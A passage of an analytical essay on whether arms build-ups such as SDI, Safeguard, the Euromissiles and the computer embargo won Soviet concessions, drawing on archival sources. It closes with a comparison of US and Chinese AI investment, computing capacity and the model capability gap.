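The harm SDI did to START is harder to measure. Moscow tied START to limits on SDI until 1989, and in October 1987 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the last obstacle was how long the two sides would commit to the ABM Treaty. But in December Akhromeyev and Nitze were still arguing about heavy missiles, sea-launched cruise missiles and how to count the bombs on a bomber. When Akhromeyev offered on-site inspections to do the counting, Nitze refused. Without SDI, the two sides might have signed START in 1988, as Gorbachev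 hoped, or they might have kept arguing over those questions for years.

These papers mostly cannot test Gaddis's claim, which concerns why the Soviet Union reformed, not what it offered at Geneva. Negotiating records also cannot settle what Gorbachev would have offered if Reagan had never given his speech. The warning of October 1986 is good evidence that fear of a race made him act with more urgency. The rest of the record suggests that he would have taken the same course without that fear, because he kept offering cuts after Washington refused the one thing he had asked for in return.

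## Did SDI strengthen Soviet hardliners?

Gorbachev needed the support of a large bureaucracy, parts of which benefited from SDI. Podvig concludes that SDI mainly emboldened hardliners, the officials and industries that saw security as confrontation and gained from the arms race. If he is right, a build-up can make a rival less willing to accept limits by strengthening opponents of limits in its government.

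### Who decided what to build and what to sign

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, made the final decisions on both weapons and treaties. The Defence Council, a smaller body led by the general secretary, settled military questions. Most proposals came from lower levels, and those for weapons and treaties reached the leadership through different channels.

New weapons began in design bureaus, engineering organisations that worked for ministries such as General Machine Building. The Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the ministries, and the party's defence industry department, where Kataev worked, oversaw them all. The Defence Ministry was the customer, but not a very independent one. A 1986 CIA memorandum described the deputy defence minister who bought the weapons as close to both military and industrial interests, and probably a conservative force in arms control.

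Positions for arms talks went through the Big Five, a Politburo commission that Savel'yev and Detinov (1995), in *The Big Five*, describe from their own part in its work. It lasted from 1969 until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Officials from the same institutions, 30 to 40 of them at a time, met as a working group to thrash out the details. Porfirenko's register of the Kataev papers lists the members:

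| Institution | Its part in the decisions | Its interest in the SDI question |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Ministry, with the General Staff | Ran the forces and knew the technical details | Wary of deep cuts and inspections |
| Military-Industrial Commission | Coordinated the arms industry | Wanted a Soviet counterpart to SDI |
| KGB | Gathered intelligence on American plans | Treated SDI as a major threat |
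| Foreign Ministry | Led the talks | Wanted agreements, above all under Shevardnadze |
| Central Committee departments | Supervised industry and foreign policy for the party | Divided |

The General Staff also had the advantage of employing most of the country's arms control experts. CNA (2024), an American research organisation, found that the military's influence on Moscow's arms control policy can vary greatly with its ability to monopolise information and keep civilians out. Diplomats had little influence over new weapons. Podvig writes that the arms industry normally made decisions without considering whether a weapon would upset the nuclear balance.

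### Why the industry got its way in 1985

The intelligence reaching Moscow helped the arms industry's case. Early in 1985 the KGB told its officers abroad to give high priority to American plans for space. The journalist David Hoffman describes the result in *Mutually Assured Misperception on SDI*, using Kataev's recollections. Kataev's offices received about ten cables a day on military and technical matters, 30 to 40% of them about SDI and missile defence. Many officers simply forwarded press clippings. Kataev thought that these officers and the military analysts feared underestimating a threat more than anything else. Since nobody could prove that SDI would fail, they reported that it might work.

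Many projects in the two packages of July 1985 predated SDI, and Hoffman adds that some had lost their purpose or their funding and were close to abandonment. Together the packages would cost tens of billions of roubles, enough to keep the design bureaus busy into the late 1980s. Albatros, the missile with a gliding warhead, also served its design bureau's interests in 1987. Podvig points out that the bureau was the only Soviet missile bureau with no intercontinental missile in development, and that it could obtain one by proposing a way past American defences.

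Leaders who doubted the July packages had no alternative to offer. The Geneva talks had produced no results, Reagan and Gorbachev had not yet met, and a detailed programme of countermeasures was two years away. Anyone who rejected the industry's plan would have had to defend doing nothing about SDI, which Moscow was denouncing as a threat. Gorbachev had been in office for four months and had no close ties to the army. According to Westwick, he was trying to appease the security establishment until early 1986.

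However, hardliners also suffered setbacks that July. CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), a declassified assessment, reports that Gorbachev removed Grigory Romanov, his rival for the leadership and the party secretary in charge of the arms industry. He also told senior officers in Minsk that the military budget would not grow between 1986 and 1990. The packages promised research without deployment, so approving them may have been a cheap way to keep the industry quiet while he held spending down. This is a guess about his motives, but it fits his refusal of a more expensive proposal from the same period to load 38 warheads onto each SS-18 missile instead of ten.

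There is good documentary evidence that SDI brought the arms industry money for research, but much less that it gave hardliners any power over the leadership, which was replacing them at the time.

### How the talks weakened them

Podvig attributes what happened next to the talks with Washington. Before the summits, a Soviet space weapons test had little downside for the leadership beyond its expense. Afterwards, a test would also have weakened Gorbachev's bargaining position, which gave the Politburo a reason to say no. Projects that lost political support soon lost their money and engineers, as the orbiting laser Skif did within about two years of being sped up.

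The CIA described part of this mechanism in October 1987, without access to Kataev's files. It judged that progress in the talks, or even the prospect of an agreement, helped Gorbachev answer critics who wanted to match the American military budget. It also judged that if neither the economy nor arms control had produced results by 1990, he might have to give ground to them and spend more on the military.

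Hardliners seem to have gained influence briefly after the Reykjavik summit collapsed. Three months later, in January 1987, a Central Committee meeting passed a resolution calling for a "comprehensive strengthening of defense", although Gorbachev's own speech to the meeting had focused on efficiency and discipline. The Politburo agreed to delinking the following month.

Personnel changes complicate Podvig's account, since some weapons may have lost support simply because their supporters lost their jobs. The chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, who had reportedly opposed moving resources from arms to civilian industry, left in October 1985 after 22 years in the post. In May 1987 a West German landed a light aircraft by Red Square, and Gorbachev used the military's embarrassment to replace the defence minister with Dmitry Yazov, the most junior of fourteen deputy ministers. Westwick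 thinks Gorbachev had more freedom to act only after that shake-up and a reshuffle of the Politburo in September 1988.

The timing supports Podvig's account of Skif, because the authorities cancelled its weapons experiments early in 1987, months before the aircraft landed. It is hard to separate the effects of the talks from those of the dismissals on the industry's wider decline after 1987.

The talks also loosened the military's hold on information. The Foreign Ministry set up its own arms control department, and Viktor Starodubov, a general widely respected for his technical knowledge of arms control, moved from the General Staff to the party's International Department. Westwick describes a new council at the Foreign Ministry whose members from the Academy of Sciences could challenge the arms industry's claims about SDI. He credits SDI with bringing these scientists into foreign policy.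 In that respect, SDI helped the hardliners' opponents, who could now make their technical argument against copying it inside the Foreign Ministry.

### The weapon the diplomats could not stop

The arms industry still won some disputes. The best documented was over IS-MU, an improved anti-satellite weapon that the Foreign Ministry tried to stop in 1989 and 1990. The existing system, first deployed in the 1970s, was nominally still on duty but badly out of date, and Moscow's 1983 moratorium on anti-satellite tests made the upgrade awkward to develop.

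Shevardnadze was then near the height of his influence over negotiations. Westwick says he dropped the SDI condition for START in 1989 without the approval of the Big Five. He could not do the same with IS-MU, an anti-satellite weapon that another ministry was building. The industry defended it, arguing that the country would need it to destroy the satellites of an American missile defence, or else as leverage in the talks.

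Podvig's sources for these arguments are notes of meetings in early 1990 and a letter that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Shevardnadze that March. Zaikov was an unlikely hardliner. The CIA had counted him among Gorbachev's closest allies, and in 1986 he reportedly told West European communists that all Soviet effort should go into modernising the economy and none into defence. If the letter expressed his own view, then responsibility for the industry was enough to make an official defend a weapon, even without a confrontational outlook.

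The industry's two arguments had conflicting implications. A government that expects to need an anti-satellite weapon will be reluctant to bargain it away, and Moscow never did. Its IS-MU anti-satellite system entered service three months before Gorbachev and Bush signed START.

SDI clearly helped the industry keep its anti-satellite programme going, since American planners were still designing satellites for the weapon to shoot at. But the Soviet Union had built anti-satellite weapons long before 1983, and the industry would probably have found another reason to continue. The programme was also only one fairly cheap system, and it did not hold up the treaty. Podvig finds that by 1990 competition for money had eliminated most of the expensive and exotic projects and left the practical ones. The talks had damaged the Soviet copies of SDI more than the weapons meant to defeat it.

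### The marshal who wanted better factories

Other evidence suggests that American technology helped reformers. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff until September 1984, had warned for years that electronics and precision weapons were changing war. In *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War*, FitzGerald (1986) reviewed his writings from 1977 to 1985 and found that he consistently predicted what an American general called the "third revolution" in Soviet military affairs. In May 1984 Ogarkov publicly doubted that Soviet forces were ready for a high-technology conventional war.

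His warnings helped reformers argue that a country that neglected its civilian industry would eventually fall behind militarily, because future armies would depend on microelectronics. An officer who accepted this could support buying fewer new weapons now in return for better factories. Gorbachev made the argument repeatedly. After the Geneva summit he reportedly told colleagues that the economic gap with the United States was hurting Soviet research and making it harder to match American forces. The CIA thought the argument won him support among senior military theorists, some of whom expected modernisation to give them better weapons eventually. Gorbachev also adopted the General Staff's view that neither side could win a nuclear war, and used it to justify deep cuts.

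The CIA believed Ogarkov himself was arguing for higher military spending, and he lost his post after pressing Konstantin Chernenko, then general secretary, too hard for money. Many officers and managers who accepted Ogarkov's diagnosis resisted Gorbachev's remedy. Marshal Akhromeyev, Ogarkov's successor, supported better productivity but feared that asking arms factories for good televisions and washing machines would mean "poorer tanks tomorrow". Arms industry managers reportedly resisted Gorbachev's policy of limiting forces to a "reasonable sufficiency" even more than the officers did, because their careers depended on introducing new weapons.

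The timing also weakens the case that SDI was the cause. Soviet economic growth slowed from 4% a year between 1966 and 1975 to 2.3% between 1976 and 1980. By the late 1970s, one faction of the leadership was calling for heavy investment in new civilian technology, and Gorbachev had sided with this faction by 1983. Ogarkov began writing about the coming revolution six years before Reagan's speech, and he worried more about conventional weapons than about missile shields.

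General technological pressure probably did help reformers, since even some officers came to believe the military needed a modern economy. The evidence for this is weaker than Podvig's evidence on the weapons programmes, because American analysts pieced the Soviet debate together from public hints and second-hand reports, and some of their sources meant their remarks to reach Washington. Gorbachev also cited the technology gap to justify moving money into civilian machinery, but the design bureaus could cite the same gap to ask for lasers.

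### The American side of the mirror

Hawks in Washington used Soviet programmes in much the same way. Hoffman quotes Reagan's order of 6 January 1984 establishing SDI, now fully declassified. It cited "growing concern over a potential Soviet breakout" from the ABM Treaty, meaning a rapid Soviet move to build the defences that the treaty banned. According to the order, this could expose the United States to nuclear blackmail.

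Part of the evidence was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was far inland, which violated the treaty's requirement that early-warning radars stand on the edge of the country. American officials suspected that it was meant to direct missile defences, while Moscow claimed that it tracked spacecraft. Hoffman writes that both were wrong, and that it was an early-warning radar the Soviet government had put inland to save money. Soviet engineers were far from building a working national missile defence.

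The order shows that Soviet secrecy gave SDI's supporters an argument. It does not prove that fear of the Soviet Union produced the programme, because Reagan had announced the idea nine months earlier and wanted a shield for its own sake. SDI then made the supporters' argument more accurate, because the Soviet packages of July 1985 were meant to prepare for such a defence. That October Reagan told radio listeners that the Soviets might "put an advanced system in space by the end of the century".

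Hoffman and Podvig agree on most of what happened on the Soviet side, but they worked from the same papers and helped each other with them, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The American order is separate evidence that officials used a rival's research to justify their own.

Soviet specialists struggled to explain why practical Americans would spend so much on a shield that their own scientists doubted. Some suspected a bluff. Kataev recalled that a few decided SDI was a cover for rescuing American arms companies from bankruptcy and paying for new military technology. Hoffman thinks they were projecting their own system onto the United States, where arms companies had much less influence over the state than design bureaus had in the Soviet Union.

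## When have other arms build-ups produced concessions?

SDI is a single case, and an unusual one, because Reagan refused to trade it for anything. In 1972 and 1987, Washington traded away weapons it had built or begun to build in return for limits on Soviet weapons. It also restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc for four decades, and since 2002 it has been building missile defences that no treaty limits. Comparing these cases helps show which build-ups produced concessions and which produced new weapons.

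### Firmness and fear

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the basic disagreement in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In his deterrence model, the rival is an opportunist who exploits weakness and is deterred by firmness. In his spiral model, the rival is mostly afraid. He mistakes weapons you bought for protection for preparations to attack and buys more of his own, which frightens you in turn. The usual examples are Hitler's Germany for the deterrence model and the European powers before 1914 for the spiral model.

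When a rival arms in response to a build-up, a government can rarely tell whether it faces an aggressor, who needs more firmness, or a frightened neighbour, who needs less. Jervis concluded from this, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, that any theory of arms control must rest on a theory of why wars happen.

Kydd (2000), in *Arms races and arms control*, built a mathematical version of the deterrence model, which game theorists had mostly neglected. Two states have a real dispute, and it is uncertain whether at least one of them can sustain higher military spending. Each arms to gain the upper hand, and the race shows who can keep going. Agreement on limits is hard while the uncertainty lasts. But a race need not make war more likely, and may make it less likely, because it leaves both sides better informed about their relative power. This is good theoretical support for outspending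 a rival, although a rival that learns it is weaker may avoid war and still refuse to sign an agreement.

*Arms and Influence* (1966), by the economist Thomas Schelling, is the classic source for the point that a threat also needs an assurance. An order to stop or be shot works only on someone who expects not to be shot if he stops.

### When giving way is the cheaper choice

These ideas fit into one rough calculation. Let *H* be the harm the rival suffers by living with the new weapon, and *C* the cost of offsetting it. A rival that refuses a deal will choose whichever is cheaper, so refusal costs min(*H*, *C*). Let *D* be the value of what it must give up in a deal, and *q* the chance that the deal really removes the threat and keeps it removed. Conceding then costs *D*, plus a (1 − *q*) chance of facing the threat anyway. The rival does better by conceding when

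*D* < *q* × min(*H*, *C*)

| Case (invented numbers) | *H* | *C* | *D* | *q* | Cost of refusing | Cost of conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong weapon and a reliable deal | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 8 | 4.8 |
| The weapon hardly works | 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Offsetting it is cheap | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 2 | 4.2 |
| The rival doubts the deal | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.4 | 8 | 8.8 |
| A weak weapon, but a small concession | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.3 |

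An arms build-up has to meet four conditions to produce concessions. The weapon has to work, or the rival has to think it will. Offsetting it has to be worse for the rival than conceding. The builder has to be willing to give it up, and the rival has to be able to trust that the bargain will hold. Meeting either of the last two conditions raises *q*.

The formula assumes that conceding doesn't make the threat worse. If it does, as Soviet officials feared it would if they cut missiles while facing an American shield, the threshold for a concession is higher. The formula also assumes that the build-up doesn't affect *q*. In a spiral, a larger build-up raises *H* but lowers *q*, because the rival sees it as evidence of bad intentions.

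### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

In March 1969 President Richard Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a missile defence with twelve sites. It was meant to stop an accidental Soviet launch or a small Chinese attack, and to protect some American missile fields. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had larger hopes. They believed that American strength in precision manufacturing, electronics and computing would eventually yield a defence far better than anything Soviet industry could build, in effect giving the United States a lasting technological lead.

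Congress was reluctant to pay for Safeguard. In August 1969 the Senate split 50-50 on the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. By autumn Laird and Packard had concluded that they would not get twelve sites any time soon, so they began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had authorised.

The American proposals of April 1970 included an option under which each country could defend only its capital. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001) suggests that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, may have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them get more money from Congress. Moscow was interested at once. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird then worried that the news would leak and weaken support in Congress for Safeguard, the American missile defense system.

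Safeguard was a poor weapon. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's staff reported that a four-site system would, against the worst threat expected in 1979, save "only about 10 Minutemen more than no defense at all", out of a force of 1,000. They still wanted to continue with Safeguard because it might serve as a bargaining chip, and they feared that Congress would kill it first. That August Kissinger admitted in private that he had "no military rationale" for the sites meant to protect missiles.

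Washington then tried to use its expected technological advantage to get better terms. In March 1971 its negotiators proposed allowing the United States four missile-defense sites and the Soviet Union one. The Soviet delegates thought this absurd, and the Americans retreated to three to one and then two to one. The treaty of May 1972 gave each country two sites. The two governments cut this to one each in 1974, and Congress soon closed the American site.

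Unequal deals are possible when the weaker side gets something else. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a limit of six tons of battleships for every ten American tons, and in return the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Nixon's negotiators offered Moscow no such compensation. Even the 1922 bargain was fragile, and Japan later cheated on its naval limits.

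The best evidence that Safeguard won a concession is the freeze on offensive missiles that accompanied the treaty. Moscow had wanted to settle missile defences first, but in May 1971 Kissinger got it to negotiate both at once. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972*, a set of American briefing notes from the month of the signing, presents the result as a success that "interrupts the momentum of Soviet programs" and leaves American plans unchanged. Those plans included MIRVs, missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. The notes were meant to promote the agreement, and the advantage did not last, because the Soviet Union went on to build its own MIRVs, including the ten-warhead SS-18. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a working paper on the talks, calls the American handling of MIRVs the "MIRV mistake".

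Moscow gave up little that it still wanted on missile defence itself. The CIA reported in August 1970 that the Soviet Union had already scaled back its plans to defend Moscow, probably because it had realised that a determined attacker could overwhelm the system. Soviet leaders had also agreed to talks before Nixon took office, so Safeguard cannot explain that decision, although the smaller missile defence that President Lyndon Johnson announced in 1967 may have helped. The case fits the last row of the table above fairly well. The United States won a concession that mattered little to Moscow in return for limits on a weak weapon, which Washington was willing to trade because of Congress.

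### The missiles in Europe

The dispute over missiles in Europe is the strongest case for building up in order to negotiate. In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO answered in 1979 with a "dual track" decision to prepare American missiles for deployment in Europe while offering to negotiate. NATO was therefore willing to trade the new missiles from the start. In 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would deploy none of them if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own intermediate-range missiles.

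The United States had set a precedent by removing its missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement of the 1962 Cuban crisis, according to *Milestones*. But Moscow was not interested in such a deal in 1981, and it left the talks two years later when the American missiles arrived.

The Pershing II was the weapon that mattered most to Soviet leaders, who believed it could reach Moscow in minutes and kill them before they could respond. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton quote Gorbachev calling it "a gun pressed to our temple" while he prepared for a summit. American specialists insisted that it had neither the range nor the accuracy for such a strike, but Soviet leaders never believed them. In the formula, *H* is the harm that the rival expects, so the Soviet belief counts even if the specialists were right. The missile was also hard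 to offset, because NATO deployed 108 of them and the Moscow defences then under construction could stop 35 at most.

Moscow was less attached to its own missiles than their number suggested. Kataev told interviewers that the defence minister and three party secretaries had decided to deploy the SS-20 without expert advice, under heavy pressure from design bureaus and factories. Soviet military studies of 1968 and 1972 had undermined the case for fighting a nuclear war in Europe. Official plans called for troops to advance 150 kilometres a day, but the studies found that they could not manage 50 on a nuclear battlefield and that radiation would kill most of them. Gorbachev later said that deploying the SS-20 had been a mistake because it let the Americans bring in the Pershing II.

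There is also good evidence against the view that the build-up produced concessions. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that "Reagan's belligerence backfired". Moscow made no new proposals and settled in for a long confrontation. That account is accurate for 1983 to 1985, when the spiral model fits better. The American missile deployment led the Soviet Union to leave the talks, but it also gave Soviet leaders a reason to want a treaty. Gorbachev, who was willing to act on that reason, came to power in 1985, but not because of the deployment.

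In one case, a threat produced a concession almost on its own. In April 1987 Shultz told Gorbachev that if the Soviet Union kept its Oka missile, the United States would have to deploy something similar in Europe. Gorbachev gave up the Oka, although its tested range was below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold, and the Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of the missiles.

Gorbachev made the concession by keeping the military out of the room. Marshal Akhromeyev, who normally attended such meetings, was invited only to the part after the concession. The defence minister called the decision a "state crime", and the leadership threatened party discipline against officers who objected. It took about six months to bring the military into line. Shultz's threat worked because Gorbachev was willing to overrule his generals, and Andropov or Chernenko might not have been.

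### The computer embargo

From 1948 the United States and its allies limited what their companies could sell to the communist countries, through a committee called CoCom that came to include Japan and most of NATO. The list of banned goods had more than 500 items. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese 2023) argues that the computer part of this embargo, combined with Reagan's military build-up and diplomacy, worked as coercion. Leese, an American naval officer, wants to apply the lesson to China.

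His best evidence is a remark by Marshal Ogarkov, who told the American journalist and former official Leslie Gelb in 1983 that "we will never be able to catch up with you in modern arms" without an economic revolution. Ogarkov doubted that an economic revolution was possible without a political one. Gelb published the remark only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, but it agrees with what Ogarkov was writing in the early 1980s. A 1979 war game had also given the Soviets a specific reason to worry. Planners tested their strategy for Europe against Assault Breaker, an American scheme for destroying tank columns far behind the front with guided weapons, and found that the strategy would be useless if Assault Breaker worked as advertised.

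Leese's own history shows that the embargo was only one cause of the Soviet lag. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a military computer scientist, proposed linking the armed forces' computers into a network that civilian planners could also use. The military dismissed him from his post, and he lost his party membership. Rival ministries built separate systems and refused to cooperate. In 1970 planners ordered a 260% increase in computer production, which the industry could not deliver even by copying IBM machines.

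Soviet leaders turned to buying instead, since relations with the West were improving and Western firms were willing to sell. They ended most of their independent development and stole what they could not buy. When Washington tightened export rules again in the 1980s, the Soviet Union was more dependent on Western technology than before. On this account, a period of Western sales contributed as much to Soviet weakness as decades of export restrictions did. American officials still dispute this point when they decide which chips China may buy.

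The clearest concession came through trade. In 1974 Washington raised the limit on the computers that firms could export without special permission, on the condition that Westerners based in the Soviet Union could inspect the machines and reduce their power if it exceeded the agreed level. Accepting resident foreign inspectors was remarkable for a state as closed as the Soviet Union. Critics in Congress objected that inspectors could check how a computer was used but could not stop Soviet engineers from learning how to build one. Even so, Moscow had accepted supervision to get something it wanted.

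In the 1980s Washington made no comparable offer on computers. Leese credits Reagan's whole campaign with changing Soviet policy, and quotes Shevardnadze's later remark that the Soviet Union could achieve nothing without normal relations with the United States. But he identifies no concession that Moscow made in return for computers, and no terms on which Washington would have lifted the embargo. He also concedes that embargoes have "limited effects". Controls that offer no terms for their removal can weaken a rival, and Ogarkov's despair suggests that these did. A weakened rival may make concessions for its own reasons, but the country imposing the controls cannot count on getting the ones it wants.

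### Missile defence without a treaty

Officials who hoped to return to missile defence had insisted on a clause in the ABM Treaty that let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. Soviet negotiators had called the clause unnecessary. President George W. Bush used it in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. He cited the danger of missiles from countries such as North Korea. The United States then installed a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California.

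Russia continued arms control with the United States. In May 2002 it signed a treaty that reduced deployed strategic warheads on both sides to between 1,700 and 2,200, and in 2010 it signed New START, which set lower limits. But the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Moscow announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Washington had sought that ban for years and lost it by leaving the ABM Treaty.

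In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a set of new weapons that he described as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, take this as evidence that missile defence gives Russia and China a powerful reason to build ways around it. Putin's explanation calls for some caution, because he had a strong motive to blame Washington. One of the weapons, the gliding warhead Avangard, grew out of the Albatros project of 1987, so Russian engineers were working on it while the treaty was still in force. The withdrawal probably helped such projects survive and get funding, much as SDI had helped the Soviet arms industry.

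China is also enlarging its nuclear arsenal, and missile defence is plausibly part of the cause. Nobody outside Beijing can say how large a part, because China's leaders have never published a full explanation, and worries about an American first strike or a war over Taiwan could also produce it.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much more ambitious system, now called Golden Dome, to stop missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out the order in full would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The general in charge says his programme will cost $185 billion over ten, but the two figures describe different systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he said in September that the first stage, due in 2028, would focus on surprise attacks against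 American leaders and attacks by "rogue" states. More advanced technologies, including beam weapons, would follow by 2035. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027.

The narrower first stage should worry Moscow and Beijing less than the original order. Lamb and Grego think it will not reassure them much, because planners who need years to build a missile must prepare for what the shield could become. The cheapest response is to put more warheads on existing missiles. Russia can do this quickly, and no treaty has forbidden it since New START expired in February 2026.

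Congress is again the weak point. In November 2026 a Republican-led committee cut Trump's $17 billion request for Golden Dome, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. The committee was not voting against missile defence; it objected to relying on special budget bills, which it said threatened the programme's success. The programme's deputy director said the same week that work was continuing on money already committed, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). In 1969, doubts about funding led Laird and Packard to support a treaty, but nothing similar has happened in Trump's Pentagon.

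### Testing the conditions

| Case | Did the rival expect it to work? | Did offsetting it cost more than conceding? | Would the builder trade it? | Could the rival trust the deal? | What the rival gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Partly | Yes, because the concession was small | Yes | Yes, with equal limits and checks by satellite | Limits on its own defences, and a missile freeze |
| Missiles in Europe | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1979 | Yes, with inspections | All its intermediate-range missiles, and the Oka |
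| Computer embargo | Yes | Unclear, as Moscow could buy and steal | Only in the 1970s | Never tested in the 1980s | Resident inspectors in the 1970s |
| Missile defence after 2002 | Enough to worry about | No | No | Doubtful | Nothing in return for limits |

The quality of the weapon matters less than one might expect. Safeguard barely worked and still helped to produce a treaty, while the embargo did real damage and won few identifiable concessions. The builder's willingness to trade best separates the cases that produced concessions from those that didn't. That is partly true by definition, since a weapon can't be traded if its owner won't give it up. But Moscow also had evidence that Washington was willing. In August 1969 it could watch the Senate nearly kill Safeguard, and in the early 1980s it could see huge crowds in Western Europe marching against the American missiles. This opposition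 weakened the threat but made the offer to trade believable. Even a large advantage gives no basis for a trade if its owner means to keep it permanently.

Four cases can't settle much. All involve the United States, three involve the same rival, and the Soviet archives for the early 1970s remain mostly closed. Someone who favours the deterrence model can also object that a build-up may succeed by preventing aggression, which these cases wouldn't show. That is a fair defence of arming, but it doesn't support the claim that arming produces agreements.

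The condition of trust has become harder to meet. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States left it after accusing Russia, with good evidence, of deploying a forbidden cruise missile. China belonged to neither treaty, but its officials can consider how both ended when they estimate *q* for an American promise.

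## How large is the American lead in AI, and how much does it cost to follow?

American spending on AI can put pressure on China only if it produces a lasting capability gap. American companies invest about eight times as much a year in AI infrastructure as China plans to. The largest American AI data centre has about fourteen times the computing capacity of one of China's largest. Yet the strongest Chinese model that anyone can download is only about three months behind the best American model sold to the public.

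### Spending

Five American companies expect to invest as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon plans $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. At that rate, they would invest about as much every two weeks as SDI had cost by 1993, a little over $30 billion, ignoring inflation. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, estimates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will together invest more than $720 billion, nearly three times what they invested two years earlier.

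The figures measure capital expenditure, which is spending on buildings, chips and other equipment. They leave out salaries and electricity but include things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The companies have promised even more for later years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports a Bloomberg count for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle that includes $1.3 trillion for future leases, some lasting 30 years. A Morgan Stanley analysis in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) also puts the total at about $3 trillion, for seven companies. The two counts overlap, so they should not be added together.

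*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports $532 billion of planned investment in China over five years, or about $106 billion a year. The eightfold difference is only a rough guide because the Chinese figure is for planned rather than actual spending, it comes from a small trade site, and construction is cheaper in China.

American spending also depends on investors' patience. In the third quarter of 2026, all five companies except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. At the end of October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value in a day, partly over fears about this spending. Lambeth and Lewis thought a Soviet planner could reasonably bet that Congress would tire of SDI. A Chinese planner could make the same bet about American investors and AI.

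### Computing capacity

A dollar buys less computing power in China because export controls keep the best chips out, so counting chips gives a better comparison than comparing spending. Cottier and Bye (2026), analysts who work with the research group Epoch AI, did this in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* for a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. They used satellite photographs of the cooling units on and around the buildings to estimate how much heat the units could remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so this gave them an estimate of the power available to the chips, 286 megawatts in four buildings. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside. The three buildings already running probably hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the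 older 910B.

Huawei's Horinger data centre has an estimated capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and Huawei's 910C does about 76% as much work. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about fourteen times Horinger's capacity. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, projects 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

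Comparing single sites could mislead if China spread its chips across more of them, but judging by chip sales, the United States still appears to be ahead. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of the 910C and 600,000 of the 910B by the end of March 2026. If a 910B counts for half a 910C, that is about 920,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Colossus 2 alone has. The total omits Huawei's later sales, chips from other Chinese makers, and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad.

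*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, based on the number of chips and the performance of each. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to make much more of it by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei by then, up from nearly three times in 2026. The software for Chinese chips is also unstable and badly documented, so Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips where they can get them.

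China has much less trouble with buildings and electricity than with chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China at the end of 2026, against 56 in the United States. Most of this capacity may have nothing to do with AI, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Even so, the gap is about 2 to 1 in power and perhaps 25 to 1 in chip output, which suggests that China could run far more AI chips than it can obtain.

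### Months behind

Most measurements of the capability gap compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with the closed models that American companies sell access to. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison is a reasonable proxy for the gap between China and the United States, though it would leave out a strong Chinese model whose developer kept the parameters private.

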